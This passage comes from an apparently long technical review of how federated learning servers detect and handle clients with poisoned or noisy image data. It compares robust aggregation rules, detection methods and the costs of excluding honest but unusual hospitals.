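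The study also gives the noise strengths missing from *PCDM*, the 2026 paper with the accuracy results described earlier. Light noise has a variance of 0.1 and heavy noise 0.3 (standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.55). Salt-and-pepper noise covers 30% of pixels. With 30% malicious clients and IID data, the accuracy figures in the two papers match to a tenth of a percentage point, even though the papers describe federations of different sizes. The figures probably come from the same runs and should not count as independent evidence.

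### Noise in medical images

One recent study compares the effects of noise on grayscale and colour images using the same network, but it reports harm for each dataset and detection only overall. In *FED-FBD*, Chen and McMillan (2026) trained ResNet-18 with six clients, one of them malicious. Their system keeps six copies of the model, which they call "colours", a name unrelated to the colour of the images. The malicious client could train only three of the copies.

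The table shows how much the attack changed the three exposed copies. AUC here measures how well a model classifies medical images, not how well a server detects attackers. The no-attack column gives the AUC of all six copies combined.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training images per client | AUC without attack | Change under noise | Change under label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | Grayscale chest X-rays | 2 | 785 | 0.94 | −0.41 to −0.48 | −0.78 to −0.88 |
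| DermaMNIST | Colour photographs of skin lesions | 7 | 1,170 | 0.88 | −0.30 to −0.39 | −0.22 to −0.37 |
| BloodMNIST | Colour images of blood cells | 8 | 2,000 | 0.99 | About 0 | −0.06 to −0.30 |

Noise left the exposed copies close to random guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, on both datasets. Falling to that level means losing 0.44 on PneumoniaMNIST's grayscale X-rays and 0.38 on DermaMNIST's colour skin photographs, which is roughly what happened on each. Noise seems to have done more damage on the X-rays mostly because the AUC started higher there.

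Noise hardly affected BloodMNIST, so the two colour datasets gave opposite results, and colour cannot explain the difference. The amount of data might, because the damage was smallest where each client had the most images. But three datasets are too few to tell, they also differ in subject and number of classes, and all runs used the same random seed.

To detect attacks, the server checked each copy's loss on validation images for unusually high values. This detected between 39% and 76% of attacks with few false alarms, and noise was harder to detect than label flipping. Chen and McMillan don't break these figures down by dataset. A method based on loss should work best where an attack does the most harm, so noise was probably easier to detect on the grayscale X-rays than on the colour blood cells. That would contradict the claim that poisoned data is easier to detect in colour images, but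 it is inferred from the damage rather than from measured detection rates.

The server's method for finding unusual values may also limit detection. If it compares the six copies with each other and three are equally damaged, each damaged copy is only one standard deviation above the average, however severe the damage. Chen and McMillan do not give the cut-off or explain exactly how they calculated the scores.

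A bigger problem is that they do not say what the malicious client added noise to, or how much noise it added. If it added noise to its parameters instead of its images, the results are not about data-level poisoning.

### The colour of a backdoor trigger

In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) tested how colour affects the success of an attack, but not how it affects detection. Ten clients, two of them malicious, trained a model to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces. Each malicious client used an image-editing model to add a face mask or sunglasses to 300 of its 1,000 photographs, and labelled those photographs with the wrong hair colour. The researchers changed only whether the accessory was black or white.

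The accessory closer to the target hair colour always worked better. For example, black sunglasses made the model classify black hair as blond in 87.9% of cases, and white ones did so in 94.1%. Herath and colleagues put the typical advantage at 3% to 7%. Across their eight comparisons, it ranged from 3 to 14 percentage points, but the largest gap comes from a setting where results varied greatly between runs.

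The black and white masks differ only in brightness, so converting the photographs to grayscale would preserve the difference between them. The experiment therefore shows little about whether colour patterns matter. It also includes no noisy or grayscale images. Its design is still useful because the experimenters edited the same original photographs in each version and kept the number of poisoned examples fixed.

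### Differences that can be mistaken for colour

The studies that include both types of image differ in more than the number of channels:

| Study | Grayscale images and network | Colour images and network | Results that could bear on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallaji and colleagues | EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Model accuracy with each defence |
| Sun and colleagues | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, six convolutional layers | Detection counts, for Fashion-MNIST only |
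| Chen and McMillan | PneumoniaMNIST, ResNet-18 | DermaMNIST and BloodMNIST, ResNet-18 | Detection range for all datasets together |

There also seems to be no study that measures how easy random feature dropout is to detect in both colour and grayscale images. The salt-and-pepper results on Fashion-MNIST are the closest substitute, but that noise turns about half of the affected pixels white, so it is easy to see on a black background.

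How hard a dataset is to classify can affect detection. Even without an attack, Sun and colleagues' models were far more accurate on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. A model that is nearly always right has little loss on clean images, so a loss-based detector can detect small problems. On a harder dataset, the model's ordinary mistakes may hide them.

A harder task can also make an attack easier to notice. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy usually dropped after a round with more than two malicious clients, and took more rounds to recover on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A server that monitors accuracy would have longer to notice the drop on the colour datasets, but Sun and colleagues attribute the slower recovery to task complexity.

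In the Glasgow experiments, the entropy score's AUC for noisy clients differed by 0.05 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two colour datasets tested with the same network and the same noise. A gap of that size between one grayscale dataset and one colour dataset would therefore be weak evidence that colour affects detection.

### A controlled test

A fair test would change colour while leaving the pictures alone, and change the background while leaving colour alone. Four comparisons would cover the main explanations:

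| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 in colour and in grayscale | Colour, with the same scenes |
| Colour CIFAR-10 with separate noise and with shared noise | Damage to the chromatic pattern |
| MNIST with white strokes and with coloured strokes | Colour, in very simple images |
| MNIST with a black background and with a mid-grey background | Background, without colour |

In the MNIST comparison, the experimenters should choose each image's colour at random. If every 7 were red, the model could recognise 7s by colour, which would make the task easier. The first two comparisons should also include versions with dropped pixels and dropped channel values. If colour itself helps, detection should be better for colour CIFAR-10 than for grayscale CIFAR-10, and the gap should shrink when all channels share the noise. If the black background explains the results on MNIST, changing it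 to grey should make noise harder to detect and dropout easier to detect.

The same network can process the colour and grayscale versions if the experimenters copy each grayscale image into all three channels. They must add the noise before copying, because adding separate noise to each channel afterwards would create coloured specks in a grey picture, and any difference between channels would reveal the attack.

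Harris and colleagues' results suggest that the colour model would still be more accurate. The experimenters could therefore compare detection twice, once after the same number of rounds and once when both models reach the same accuracy.

Equal noise is harder to define. In the worked example, each colour channel has a variance of 0.0625. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a variance of 0.09, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.69. Averaging the channels gives a grayscale image with a variance of 0.058, which has the same ratio when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.29. For the MNIST example, a standard deviation of 0.37 gives that ratio.

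But averaging the colour channels reduces noise added separately to each one to 0.17, so matching the noise in brightness instead would require grayscale noise of only 0.17. Both matching rules are reasonable but could lead to different answers, so experimenters should use both. If colour made detection easier under both rules, that would be strong evidence that it helps.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is a good example of how to test detection from the images themselves. The study used ResNet-18 classifiers for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and added Gaussian noise at three strengths. It varied the share of affected images from 10% to 100% and the number of images the detector could examine from 10 to 10,000. This design can show how few images a detector needs, which is more informative than testing only whether it can find heavy noise in a large collection.

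Their noise levels were 1, 10 and 100, or 0.004, 0.04 and 0.39 on a scale of 0 to 1 if the pixel values ran from 0 to 255. The calculations above predict an advantage for colour near the middle level. A test that used only noise of 0.3 could miss that advantage, because detection from the images would be nearly perfect with or without colour.

The experimenters should then give the same corrupted images to clients in a federation and measure how well the corruption can be detected from the updates alone. Each setting also needs control runs without corruption, as in the Glasgow experiments.

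A handful of runs would not be enough to compare the colour and grayscale versions. If the detection AUC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and colour truly changes it by 0.05, the experimenters would need about 63 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same data split and random seeds for both versions would reduce this to about 32 pairs of runs if the paired results had a correlation of 0.5.

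## Can a server act on suspicion without shutting out honest clients?

A model update depends on the model the client received, the client's data and how it trained, but not on why the data look as they do. If an attacker adds noise to one hospital's images and a faulty sensor produces identical images at another, the two hospitals send the same update, apart from random differences in training, so no analysis of those updates can reveal which hospital has an attacker.

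Most kinds of data-level poisoning have an innocent counterpart:

| Deliberate corruption | Innocent cause of similar data |
|---|---|
| Adding noise | A cheap or faulty sensor, or dim light |
| Dropping pixels | Dead pixels or damaged files |
| Changing colours | Indoor lighting, or a different scanner or tissue stain |
| Relabelling one class as another | A mistake in a hospital's label codes |
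| Leaving a client with an odd mix of examples | A clinic that treats rare diseases |

Some defences don't try to separate the two columns. *GShield*, for instance, aims to filter out "malicious or low-quality contributions" together.

Rare classes are the easiest innocent cause to recognise. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, use the fact that an honest client's update is roughly a mixture of the updates that each class would produce alone:

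$$\Delta \approx \sum_c a_c\, g_c, \qquad a_c \ge 0$$

Here $g_c$ is the update for class $c$, which the server calculates from 20 trusted examples, and $a_c$ is the amount of that class in the mixture. A clinic that sees only rare diseases still fits this formula, while a client that reverses its update generally does not. The formula assumes that images of a given class look alike at every client, so its guarantees don't cover images from a different scanner or images with a colour cast.

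The same study used a training method that deliberately enlarges the updates of clients the model serves poorly. A cruder filter based on update length rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the fifth of honest clients that the model served worst, but caught only 61% to 69% of malicious updates. FUSE rejected 0% to 10% of the updates from the same honest clients and caught 86% to 99.8% of malicious ones. All the attacks were tampered updates, so these figures don't measure how either method handles noisy images.

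### Most flagged clients can be honest

Suppose a federation has 100 clients, five of them malicious, and a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. The detector flags four of the five attackers and about 10 of the 95 honest clients. Only about 30% of the flagged clients are malicious, and the detector misses one attacker.

The share of flagged clients that are malicious falls sharply when attackers are rarer. If one client in a thousand is malicious, which is Shejwalkar and colleagues' practical limit for data poisoning, the same detector flags 80 attackers and 9,990 honest clients in a federation of 100,000, so fewer than 1% of the flagged clients are malicious.

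Checking clients repeatedly helps only if the detector's mistakes are random. Suppose the server gives each client a reputation, equal to the share of past rounds in which the detector did not flag it, and weights its updates accordingly. If false alarms fall on honest clients at random, honest clients end up with reputations of about 0.9 and attackers with 0.2, and the five attackers' share of the total weight drops from 5% to 1.2%. If the detector instead flags the same 10 honest clients every time because they all use an unusual scanner, their reputations fall to zero and the model learns nothing from that scanner's images.

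Permanent bans are worse when the detector's mistakes are random. A server that bans a client the first time the detector flags it would lose 65% of its honest clients within ten rounds.

### Robust aggregation rules

A server can also limit the influence of unusual updates without labelling any client as bad. Robust aggregation rules do this by replacing the average with a calculation that a few extreme values cannot shift far. In the three common rules below, $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the maximum number assumed to be bad.

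The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The **trimmed mean**, described earlier, drops $f$ values at each end:

$$\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f}\Delta_{(i)}$$

where $\Delta_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. **Krum** compares whole updates. It gives each client the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to client $i$'s, and uses only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, commonly $n-f$ of them.

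In a simple example with five clients, one parameter and $f = 1$, clients A, B and C have similar data and send 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. D is an honest clinic with a different scanner and sends 0.30. The server would want the average of these four, 0.165. E either tampers with its update and sends −0.50, or trains on noisy images, which weaken its update to 0.06.

| Rule | E tampers | E has noisy images |
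|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.032 | 0.144 |
| Median | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Krum | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.165 | 0.105 |

Every robust rule beats the plain average against the tampered update, and Multi-Krum gets the ideal answer because it drops only E. With noisy images, the plain average comes closest to 0.165 and Multi-Krum does worst. D's Krum score is 0.058 and E's is 0.005, so Multi-Krum discards D, the honest clinic, and keeps E, the noisy client.

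The example is exaggerated, but it follows from the assumption that malicious updates are statistical outliers, which *Fairis* (2026) attributes to all three rules. *LEAN* (2026) calls the rules' brittleness to legitimate differences in data a critical weakness. *ByzFL* (2025) implements one remedy, which is to make honest updates more alike before applying the rule, for example by mixing each update with its nearest neighbours. Another is to average clients' updates in random groups first, but this needs more than $2f$ groups, and small federations may have too few clients to form them.

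### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

In the *PCDM* experiments, Sun and colleagues used ResNet-18 to compare several aggregation rules with and without malicious clients. The malicious clients trained on images from a generative model built for the attack. LASA is a newer rule that can reject some layers of a client's model and keep others. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Malicious clients | Plain average | Multi-Krum | LASA |
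|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 90.25 | 83.51 | 91.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 84.73 | 82.79 | 85.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 65.99 | 52.66 | 63.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 55.26 | 50.68 | 61.15 |

Multi-Krum was less accurate with no attackers than plain averaging was with 30% attackers. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, more than noisy images did in all but one of the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, though those used other networks. Its accuracy hardly falls as the share of attackers grows, which can look like robustness if plain averaging's accuracy without attackers isn't reported.

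LASA offers a better trade-off. On CIFAR-100, it lowers accuracy by 2.0 points without an attack and raises it by 5.9 points when 30% of clients are malicious, so it improves accuracy on average if the chance of such an attack is above about one in four. On CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy even without an attack.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured the same loss in performance on data from real medical centres. The study used simple linear models on heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer data from six regions and skin photographs from six centres. The table shows performance when the server guards against one attacker but none is present, and every client has equal weight. The measures are ordinary accuracy for heart disease, how often the model correctly ranks two patients' survival for breast cancer, and accuracy averaged over the classes for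 skin lesions.

| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Krum | not valid | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Multi-Krum | not valid | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

Krum and Multi-Krum need at least $2f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ attackers, so they cannot guard against even one attacker among four hospitals. Krum does badly on skin lesions because it uses only one centre's update per round and never selected the largest centre, which holds 53% of the images.

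Centred clipping does almost no harm to honest clients. It shortens any update that lies too far from a reference point but keeps its direction, so an unusual client still influences the global model.

Unusual clients lose influence, whatever their size. On the heart data, the median gave the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, about half of an equal share of influence. On the skin data, it did the same to the largest centre. Weighting the median by dataset size lets a centre with more than half the data decide the result alone. When that centre attacked, accuracy fell almost to the level of random guessing.

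Robust rules can also make an attack worse for some honest clients. In one test on the heart data, a malicious hospital used the "A Little Is Enough" attack with a shift of one standard deviation. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points under the median but hardly changed under plain averaging.

There is a theoretical case for using plain averaging when some clients have wrong labels. If a share $q$ of clients is poisoned and each poisoned client's gradient differs from the correct average by at most $A$, plain averaging is off by at most $qA$. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that when honest clients' data differ enough, no rule can improve on plain averaging by more than a constant factor. They call robust rules "too conservative" for this kind of attack. Their proof doesn't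 cover noisy images, but the bound $qA$ does, and random noise with correct labels usually makes $A$ smaller than wrong labels do.

### Giving suspicious clients less weight

A server can partly reduce a suspected client's weight instead of excluding the client. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) describes two methods that set weights using clients' losses. FedASL gives more weight to clients whose loss is near the median, and FedNolowe gives more weight to clients whose loss is low. Both assume that unreliable clients are a minority. Either method would probably reduce the weight of a client with noisy images without removing it, but would probably do the same to an honest client with difficult cases.

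In *RAB²-DEF*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera (2024) tried to spare "poor clients", their term for honest clients with skewed data. Their earlier method, DDaBA, ranked clients by accuracy on a test set held by the server, which penalises both attackers and poor clients. RAB²-DEF instead compares maps of the pixels each client's model relies on. It gives double weight to the most typical clients and zero weight to those whose maps are too different. This assumes that a poor client's model still relies on the outline of a digit, while an attacker's relies on scattered pixels.

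Under label flipping, the two methods discarded these average numbers of clients per round. There were apparently five of each kind.

| Dataset | Attackers, DDaBA | Attackers, RAB²-DEF | Poor clients, DDaBA | Poor clients, RAB²-DEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-EMNIST | 4.92 | 4.43 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.87 | 4.95 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

RAB²-DEF discarded far fewer poor clients while catching about as many attackers, except on Fed-EMNIST, where it missed a few more. Even so, 4.8% of honest clients would lie beyond its cut-off under the method's assumption that clients' distances from the most typical client follow an exponential distribution.

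Poor clients also ended up with better models under RAB²-DEF than under DDaBA, with accuracies of 88.0% and 75.9% on CIFAR-10 under label flipping. Much of that gap arises because a client discarded in the experiment has to use the model it trained alone. A real server could ignore a client's update and still send that client the shared model.

However, access to the shared model doesn't fully make up for being excluded from training. When Malkani left a hospital out of training, the model's accuracy on that hospital's patients fell by up to 34 points on the heart data and 42 points on the skin data.

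### Excluding every malfunctioning client

Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *ASMR*, take the opposite view and exclude harmful clients whatever their intent. Their server measures the angle between every pair of client models. For each client $p$ it calculates a density, $r_p$, which is 1 divided by the client's average angular distance from the others, and then an outlier factor:

$$\text{OF}(p) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{o \neq p}\frac{r_o}{r_p}$$

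A client far from the rest has a low density and so a high factor. The server sorts the factors, finds the largest gap between neighbouring values, and excludes every client above that gap. The server therefore doesn't need to know how many bad clients there are.

The test used ten clients and 100,000 images of colorectal tissue. In one experiment, three clients had images with simulated blood cells or grease spots over the tissue, severe enough to cut the shared model's accuracy by 50% to 60%. In another, four clients each had a 75% chance of malfunctioning in any round. The outlier filters Multi-Krum and DnC always excluded three clients. The table shows results for the image artefacts.

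| Method | Recall, fixed number | False positive rate, fixed | Recall, varying number | False positive rate, varying | Accuracy, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASMR | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 93.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 100% | 0% | 83.3% | 7.1% | 62.1% |
| DnC | 90.8% | 3.9% | 77.1% | 7.8% | 77.2% |

This is direct evidence that a server can find clients with badly damaged images from their models alone. The false positive rate of zero is weak evidence of how the method would treat honest but unusual clients, because the experimenters divided one pool of images at random, which gave all honest clients similar data. They acknowledge that their dataset is homogeneous.

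ASMR's rule, as described, also excludes at least one client in every round, even if all are honest, because there is always a largest gap. The experiments barely test this case, since all four unreliable clients behaved normally at the same time in only about 0.4% of rounds in the varying test.

### Letting each client choose its partners

A model that is useless to one hospital may be useful to another with the same scanner. Personalised aggregation lets each client build its own average. LIGHTYEAR, the method in *Beyond Parameter Space*, does this without a server:

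1. Each client trains a model and sends it to all the others.
2. The receiving client runs each model on its own validation images and builds a table, $K$, called a neural tangent kernel. The entry for two images shows how strongly a small training step on one would affect the prediction for the other. To save computation, the step changes only the network's last layer.
3. It compares each table with the one from its own model.
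4. It averages the models whose agreement score is at least 0.6, and moves its own model towards that average by a step that shrinks each round.

The agreement score between clients $i$ and $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\langle K_i, K_j\rangle}{\lVert K_i\rVert\,\lVert K_j\rVert}$$

after centring both tables. It works like a correlation, and 1 means that the two models relate the images to each other in the same way.

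Konstantin and colleagues tested LIGHTYEAR on five datasets. Camelyon17 is the most relevant, because its tissue images come from five hospitals with three types of scanner. The table shows average accuracy in per cent when malfunctioning clients added parameter noise.

| Method | FEMNIST, 1 of 8 bad | FEMNIST, 7 of 8 bad | Camelyon17, 1 of 5 bad | Camelyon17, 4 of 5 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.0 | 31.2 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
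| ASMR | 86.1 | 70.6 | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| Krum | 68.6 | 70.1 | 80.2 | 70.1 |
| LIGHTYEAR | 90.7 | 81.4 | 89.5 | 77.7 |

Camelyon17 has two classes, so random guessing gives about 50% accuracy. With one bad client, ASMR did no better on this dataset than plain averaging, although it had worked almost perfectly on tissue images distributed to clients at random. The two experiments used different tasks and networks, but the result is consistent with the concern that real differences between hospitals cause errors in detectors tuned on uniform data.

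Differences between scanners also affect LIGHTYEAR. Agreement scores were lowest on Camelyon17, and Konstantin and colleagues set the threshold cautiously because models from honest clients can score low and still be useful.

The tests covered only parameter noise, sign flipping and random weights, not noisy images. A client with a noisy scanner would evaluate other models on its own noisy validation images, so it might choose partners with similar scanners. That could suit its patients well. Consistently swapped labels might go undetected. If the method uses the network's raw class scores, the table depends only on the features that reach the last layer, not on which class name goes with them.

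The method requires far more communication in large federations. Five hospitals need 20 transfers per round instead of 10, but 100 clients need 9,900 instead of 200. Every client, including any malicious one, also sees every other client's model.

### When exclusion is worth it

Excluding an honest client costs the accuracy its data would have added, $L$. Keeping a malicious client costs $D$, the damage it does compared with its simply being absent. If $p$ is the probability that the client is malicious, exclusion improves expected accuracy when

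$$p > \frac{L}{L+D}$$

Malkani measured both quantities by comparing runs that included an attacking client to otherwise identical runs without that client. The attacks were label flipping and several kinds of tampered update. The table applies the formula to the results for plain, equally weighted averaging.

| Client | $L$ (points) | $D$ (points) | Exclude if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland, heart disease | 8.2 | 7.2 | 53% |
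| Hungary, heart disease | 12.8 | 3.0 | 81% |
| Northeast, breast cancer | 3.8 | 18.8 | 17% |
| Largest centre, skin lesions | 10.6 | 8.5 | 55% |

In the earlier example with 100 clients, a flagged client had a 30% chance of being malicious. That probability would justify excluding only the Northeast region. The clients in this comparison are all large, whereas a single phone among millions adds so little that excluding it barely reduces accuracy. Accuracy does suffer if the server excludes every phone with the same cheap camera.

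Intent matters less for a client with noisy images, because its data affect the model in the same way whether or not someone corrupted them on purpose. If the noise does no measurable harm, as in the Glasgow experiments, $D$ is zero or negative and exclusion cannot improve accuracy. If the images are as badly damaged as those in the *ASMR* test, excluding the hospital is justified even if it is honest, at least until it repairs its scanner.

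A server can immediately reject absurdly large updates without harming honest clients, because no normal training run multiplies an update by $10^{20}$. In less obvious cases, limiting each client's influence is a safer first response than banning a client. In a federation of ten hospitals, the operator can also call a hospital with strange updates and ask it to check its images, which would tell the operator more than any further analysis of the updates.
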